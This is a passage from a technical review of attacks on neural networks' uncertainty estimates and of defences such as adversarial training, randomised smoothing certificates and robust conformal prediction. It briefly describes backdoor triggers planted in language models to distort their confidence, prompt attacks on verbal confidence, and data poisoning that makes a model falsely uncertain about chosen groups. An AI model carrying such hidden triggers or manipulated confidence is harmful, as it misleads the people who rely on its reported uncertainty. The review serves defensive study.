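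Another experiment used a Bayesian neural network that predicts a wine's quality from its chemical measurements. An attack on both the mean and the variance raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from nearly 0 to more than 0.9. In a related test, attackers with varying knowledge of the network and its data tried to raise the wine's estimated value from about 1.4 to 3. An attacker who did not know the network's architecture did almost as well as one with full access. An attacker with a third of the training data missed the target by 0.73 on average, and one who knew only the seven least informative of the eleven measurements missed it by 1.36.

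### Comparing attacks with different goals

A network that resists one of these attacks may still be vulnerable to another. In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a common measure, the *uncertainty span*. It is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce for a given input within the limit ε. If an attacker can move a two-class prediction of 0.9 anywhere between 0.6 and 0.99, the entropy ranges from 0.97 to 0.08 bits, and the span is 0.89. If the entropy ranges of two inputs do not overlap, no attack within the limit can change which input has the higher entropy.

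The paper says that only its authors' earlier work had studied epistemic uncertainty under attack. But Galil and El-Yaniv had tested dropout variance, and Kopetzki and colleagues had tested Dirichlet scores. The span uses the entropy of a single prediction, so it would miss an attack that changed Beta(5,5) to Beta(50,50).

Attackers can also undermine conformal prediction sets. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that the coverage guarantee depends on new inputs resembling the calibration data, and an attacker can alter inputs so that they don't. The sets can then miss the right answer more often than promised, or become so large that they are of little use.

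Other attackers change the training data instead of the input. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) considers an attacker who deletes or duplicates training examples to change a posterior's variance but not its mean. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that whoever trains a network can also alter its confidence on a chosen region of inputs without changing its other outputs. A lender, for example, could make its model falsely uncertain about a particular group of applicants as a pretext for turning them away.

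### Language models

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so attacks on language models change the wording of the prompt or the model itself. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes a hidden trigger planted during training. When the trigger appears in a multiple-choice question, the model's probabilities move towards a pattern the attacker chose, but its preferred answer stays the same. The effect is similar to that of Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, but the attacker must be able to influence training.

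In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu found that attacks through the prompt can substantially distort the confidence that models express in words. The attacks often changed the answers too, which makes the change in confidence harder to interpret, because a different answer may deserve a different level of confidence.

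## Defences and certified limits on manipulation

Defenders can train a network on attacked inputs, or prove a limit on how far any attack of a given size could move its uncertainty score. Training a network to keep its predicted labels unchanged under attack also makes its entropy harder to manipulate, but it leaves the network underconfident, and there is little evidence on whether it protects epistemic scores. Proofs are available for any score with known bounds, but they cover only very small changes to the input and usually require thousands of runs of the network per input. They also don't establish that a stable score is correct.

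### Training on attacked inputs

*Adversarial training* replaces each training input with the slightly altered version that currently raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Engineers use it to protect predicted labels. In the paper that introduced the uncertainty span, Ledda and colleagues ask whether it also protects uncertainty estimates.

Their theoretical argument covers two classes and unlimited data. Let θ be the true probability of one class, α the network's output, and β the distance an attacker can push the output in either direction. The average loss under attack is

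−θ log(α − β) − (1 − θ) log(1 − α − β),

which is lowest at α = θ − β(2θ − 1). Without an attacker, β is 0 and the best output is θ itself. With θ = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best output is 0.74, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.83 bits. An attacker who wants false confidence therefore has further to go. An attacker who wants to raise uncertainty has to approach the decision boundary, where two-class entropy is highest, and adversarial training makes the boundary harder to reach.

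This argument is incomplete because it takes β as given and does not show that training makes it small. In the example, an attacker can still push the output from 0.74 to 0.94, which is more confident than the true probability warrants.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of such models. Their white-box attacks raised or lowered the entropy of the models' predictions on 8,000 images per dataset, changing pixels by up to eight brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. The table shows six of the models. A positive gap between accuracy and confidence means the model is underconfident.

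| Model | Accuracy under label attacks | Average entropy span | Accuracy minus confidence, no attack | Accuracy minus confidence, overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Addepalli ResNet-18 | 52% | 0.34 | +0.39 | +0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, Peng RaWideResNet | 71% | 0.37 | +0.27 | +0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom ResNet-50 | 49% | 0.82 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, Xu WideResNet | 64% | 0.92 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
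| ImageNet, Liu ConvNeXt-L | 58% | 1.35 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| ImageNet, Engstrom ResNet-50 | 29% | 2.27 | +0.06 | −0.20 |

If the entropies are in nats, as is usual, the largest possible span is 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and 6.9 for ImageNet. Most models were underconfident before the attack, as the theory predicts, but overconfidence attacks still made five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models overconfident. Models with robust labels tended to have smaller spans, but only loosely, with a rank correlation of about 0.44 after excluding one CIFAR-10 model with unreliable results.

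The attacks also made unfamiliar images look familiar. Before the attack, the entropies of six CIFAR-10 models separated familiar images from similar but unfamiliar ones with scores of 0.82 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. Under attack, five scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and the Xu model fell to 0.35, though it still scored 0.91 when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits.

All 23 models had undergone adversarial training, so these spans do not show how much it helped. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, using attacks that change confidence but not predicted labels. On ImageNet, changes of up to two brightness levels raised an ordinary ResNet50's calibration error from 3.7% to as much as 47.2%, but an adversarially trained one's only from 9.0% to 13.5%.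 One attack that raised confidence reduced the adversarially trained network's error to 0.9%, because it offset that network's underconfidence.

The protection came with worse calibration on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network had a calibration error of 20.7% before any attack, while the ordinary network's error never exceeded 18.8%, even under attack.

These results concern the confidence or entropy of a single prediction. Kopetzki and colleagues had earlier tried adversarial training on Dirichlet networks, but Ledda and colleagues found no suitable robust models that report epistemic uncertainty, so they left testing such models to future work.

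The smallest span in Ledda and colleagues' study, 0.15, came from a network built on differential equations. They mark this result as unreliable because such networks can hide the gradients that the attack follows, so another attack might succeed. Other empirical defences share this weakness, since a failed attack does not rule out a better one.

### Averaging a score over noise

A *certificate* is a guarantee that holds for every attack up to a stated size. *Randomised smoothing* is the most widely applicable way to obtain one. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed its standard form for labels in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Kumar, Levine and colleagues extended it to confidence scores in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), and their theorem holds for any score with known bounds.

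Let s(x) be a score between 0 and 1. The smoothed score g(x) is the average of s over many copies of x, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. If an attacker changes x by a Euclidean length of at most ε, the smoothed score stays between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + ε/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For g = 0.2 and ε/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, so the limits are Φ(−1.34) = 0.09 and Φ(−0.34) = 0.37.

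The limits exist because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs have overlapping distributions. An attacker can move the smoothed score furthest when the unsmoothed score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the change to the input is perpendicular to that boundary. The smoothed score then exactly reaches one of the limits. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about distinguishing two distributions, shows that no other score with the same average can move further. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it also applies to scores from ensembles, Bayesian networks and Dirichlet networks.

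### Limiting the change in an epistemic variance

For two outcomes, the epistemic variance is at most 1/4, so multiplying it by four gives a score between 0 and 1. For the clinic that refers uncertain scans to an expert, the standard deviation threshold of 0.1 becomes a rescaled variance of 0.04, and the Beta(5,5) output has a rescaled variance of 0.091. If that is also the average over the noisy copies of a scan, then with ε/σ = 0.5 an attacker can only move it to a value between 0.033 and 0.20, which corresponds to a standard deviation between 0.09 and 0.22. The lower limit is just below the clinic's threshold, so the certificate cannot guarantee that the expert sees the scan, as it can for changes shorter than 0.42σ. Lowering the score to that of Beta(50,50) would take a change of at least about 1.0σ.

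The guarantee covers only the smoothed variance, so the clinic has to base its decisions on that rather than on the original variance. The two may differ, particularly if the network treats noisy scans as unfamiliar.

The program can compute a tighter limit if it records how the scores vary between noisy copies as well as their average. Kumar and colleagues apply the formula separately to the share of copies whose score exceeds each of many levels, then combine the results. For example, if every copy scores 0.55, all these shares are 0 or 1 and no change can move the average, so the certified radius is infinite. If the program uses only the average, the limit must also hold if the score is 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so the program can guarantee an average above 0.5 only for changes shorter than 0.13σ.

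The radius is infinite only if the shares are known exactly. When they are estimated from 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, it shrinks to about 1.2σ. For the clinic, if every copy of the scan has a rescaled variance of 0.091, the same number of copies certifies referral up to about 2.7σ, compared with 0.38σ using only the estimated average.

Some second-order scores, such as the differential entropy of a Dirichlet distribution, have no fixed bounds. For these, *Detection as Regression* (2020) replaces the average with the median or another percentile. With ε/σ = 0.5, the median after an attack lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original scores, however extreme the other scores are.

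### Costs in computation and accuracy

No program can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so it has to subtract a margin for sampling error. With m copies and a permitted failure rate of a, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/a)/(2m)). For a = 0.001, this is 0.006 with 100,000 copies but 0.059 with 1,000. The larger margin would reduce the estimate of 0.091 to 0.032, already below the clinic's threshold, so the program could not certify referral. With 100,000 copies, an ensemble of ten networks needs a million runs per scan.

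Certifying a label takes fewer copies. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used 2,000 copies per ImageNet image with σ = 0.5 and certified labels against changes of length 0.14. They certified 70% of the images, and 56% were both certified and correctly classified. An ordinary ResNet50 classifies about 76% correctly but has no guarantee.

They also propose a check that takes only one extra run after the program has chosen a label. The check approved 56% of the images. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will pass it even though an attack has changed their label, but the failure rate can be higher for a particular input or group of inputs.

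The certified changes are tiny. A change of length 0.14, spread evenly over a standard 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, alters each colour value by about a tenth of a brightness level. Even Galil and El-Yaniv's smallest attack, which changed pixel values by up to 0.0005, can reach a length of 0.19. Their larger attack can reach 1.9, and with σ = 0.5 that could let an attacker move a smoothed score of 0.2 almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

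### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues calculate how badly an attack could damage calibration, which limits on individual scores do not directly show. They do this for predictions with certified labels. An attacker cannot change these labels, so correct predictions stay correct, and the attacker can only move each prediction's confidence between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The worst possible Brier score is the average over these predictions of (1 − l)² for each correct one and u² for each wrong one.

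Suppose eight of ten predictions are correct with confidence 0.9 and two are wrong with confidence 0.6. The Brier score is 0.08. With ε/σ = 0.5, the attacker can lower 0.9 to 0.78 and raise 0.6 to 0.77, so the certified Brier score is 0.16.

The expected calibration error is harder to limit because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues search for the combination of bins and confidences that gives the largest error. They also train networks on attacks that target calibration. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results only for models whose certified accuracy is close to the best.

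| Length of change | Certified accuracy | Worst calibration error found, adversarial training | Worst calibration error found, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Calibration training helped mainly against larger changes and made little difference on ImageNet. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in the table are approximate. The search may miss the worst combination, so an attacker could in principle cause a larger error. The certified Brier score doesn't have this problem. Both measures concern first-order confidence, so neither limits the damage to second-order calibration.

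### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

Robust conformal prediction aims to include the correct answer at a chosen rate even after an attacker alters the input. An early method by Asaf Gendler and colleagues smooths the score that decides which answers to include. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that the smoothed score can change by at most ε/σ, so raising the threshold by that amount keeps the correct answer in the set.

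The original guarantee ignored the error from using a finite number of noisy copies. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the corrected version often produces trivial sets, which do not help in choosing an answer. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) produces smaller sets by using the distribution of the scores, but needs about 10,000 copies per input. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reduces this to about 200.

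Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy of each calibration and test input. They certify the coverage rate instead of each score. If the sets cover the correct answer at rate c without an attack, their coverage under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − ε/σ).

With ε/σ = 0.5, ordinary coverage of 95% guarantees 87% coverage under attack. To guarantee 90%, the user has to calibrate for 96.3%. Ordinary coverage c can differ between inputs, but because the formula is convex in c, the average coverage under attack is at least the value the formula gives for the average c.

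The method took less than three minutes on 5,000 ImageNet images with a large model, while a method that used 128 copies and gave sets of similar size took almost six hours. But the faster method's sets vary more from one run to the next, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break its guarantee.

### Certified ranges for Bayesian networks

Bayesian neural networks allow a different kind of certificate that doesn't add noise to the input. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define two properties. *Probabilistic robustness* is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for every allowed change:

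P(f(x, w) ∈ S for every x ∈ T),

where T is the set of allowed inputs, S is the set of safe outputs and w is drawn from the posterior. *Decision robustness* requires the average prediction to lead to a safe decision for every input in T.

To certify a decision, their program divides the space of weights into boxes. For each box, it calculates the lowest and highest class probability that any weights in the box and any allowed input could produce. It then averages these limits, weighting each box by its posterior probability.

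Suppose three boxes hold 50%, 30% and 10% of the posterior, and the probability of a class lies between 0.90 and 0.97 in the first, 0.80 and 0.95 in the second, and 0.60 and 0.90 in the third. The remaining 10% could give any probability from 0 to 1. The average prediction then lies between 0.75 and 0.96.

Wicker and colleagues trained a network to tell speed-limit signs from warning signs. For one speed-limit sign, they proved that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel could lower the probability of the correct class below 0.81. For a nonsense sign, they proved that neither class could reach 0.75, so the network would remain uncertain under any such attack. These certificates hold with certainty for the approximate posterior, whereas certificates from smoothing have a small chance of being wrong because they rely on sampling. But the largest network had only 471,000 parameters.

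The limits also loosen easily. *BNN-DP* (2023) reports that for a small network trained on a noisy sine curve, an earlier method that considered the worst combination of weights within three standard deviations put the average output between −7.07 and 9.31. *BNN-DP* averages over the weights layer by layer and obtains much tighter limits.

The limits in both papers apply to an average prediction, not to the epistemic variance. Wicker and colleagues' boxes could be used to limit the variance as well, but the range in the example above would be wide. The variance might be 0 if all the weights gave the same probability, and it could be as high as 0.088 if the remaining 10% gave 0.

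### Certificates for second-order scores

Few published certificates cover second-order scores directly. Kopetzki and colleagues describe theirs as the first for Dirichlet networks. They use smoothing to certify a network's classification of an input as familiar or unfamiliar. For example, if 99% of an image's noisy copies have a differential entropy above the threshold for unfamiliar images, no change to the image shorter than 2.3σ can bring most copies below it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The certificate does not limit how much the entropy can change while staying above the threshold.

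Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, certify classifiers that abstain when an uncertainty score is too high. The score can be epistemic, such as one from dropout. They calculate one radius within which the classifier keeps its label and stays confident, and another within which it either keeps its label or becomes uncertain. The second radius protects against confident mistakes, and on CIFAR-10 it was up to 21% larger than the radius for a classifier that cannot abstain.

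This gain follows from the standard formula for the certified radius,

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_A and p_B are the shares of noisy copies that receive the predicted class and its closest rival. If the shares are 70% and 30%, R is 0.52σ. If the classifier abstains on half of the rival's copies, p_B falls to 15% and R rises to 0.78σ. The gain is smaller if it also abstains on copies that support the predicted class.

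*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also uses a Dirichlet distribution, but only to approximate, from a single run of the network, its predictions on noisy copies of the input. The method certifies the predicted label but not the epistemic uncertainty.

### Stable but wrong

A certificate limits how far a score can move but does not guarantee that the score is correct. Suppose a network outputs Beta(5,5) for every scan. Its epistemic variance is always 0.023, so no attack can change the score. But the correct variance is 0 for the ambiguous batch and 0.25 for the mixed one, and the clinic would send every scan to the expert. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that certified confidence likewise comes with no guarantee of calibration.

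The Addepalli network, a milder example, had one of the smallest entropy spans on CIFAR-10, but its confidence was 39 percentage points below its accuracy even without an attack. Ranking networks by span alone would place such a network near the top because it is uncertain about almost everything.

Smoothing can have a similar effect. A larger σ narrows the certified range, but heavy noise also makes different images look alike, so their smoothed scores become more similar. Emde and colleagues found that on ImageNet, less noise gave better certified Brier scores for small changes to the input, while more noise was better for large changes. A fair comparison of certificates therefore has to include how well the smoothed score performs on unaltered inputs.

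Repeated labels can supply this evidence for groups of inputs. Suppose they show that a group of scans has a true epistemic variance of 0.05, while the smoothed estimates average 0.06. If certificates guarantee that no attack can move any of these estimates by more than 0.02, their average under attack stays between 0.04 and 0.08. As long as the attack does not change the scans' true probabilities, this average is wrong by at most 0.03, although the estimates for individual scans may be further off.
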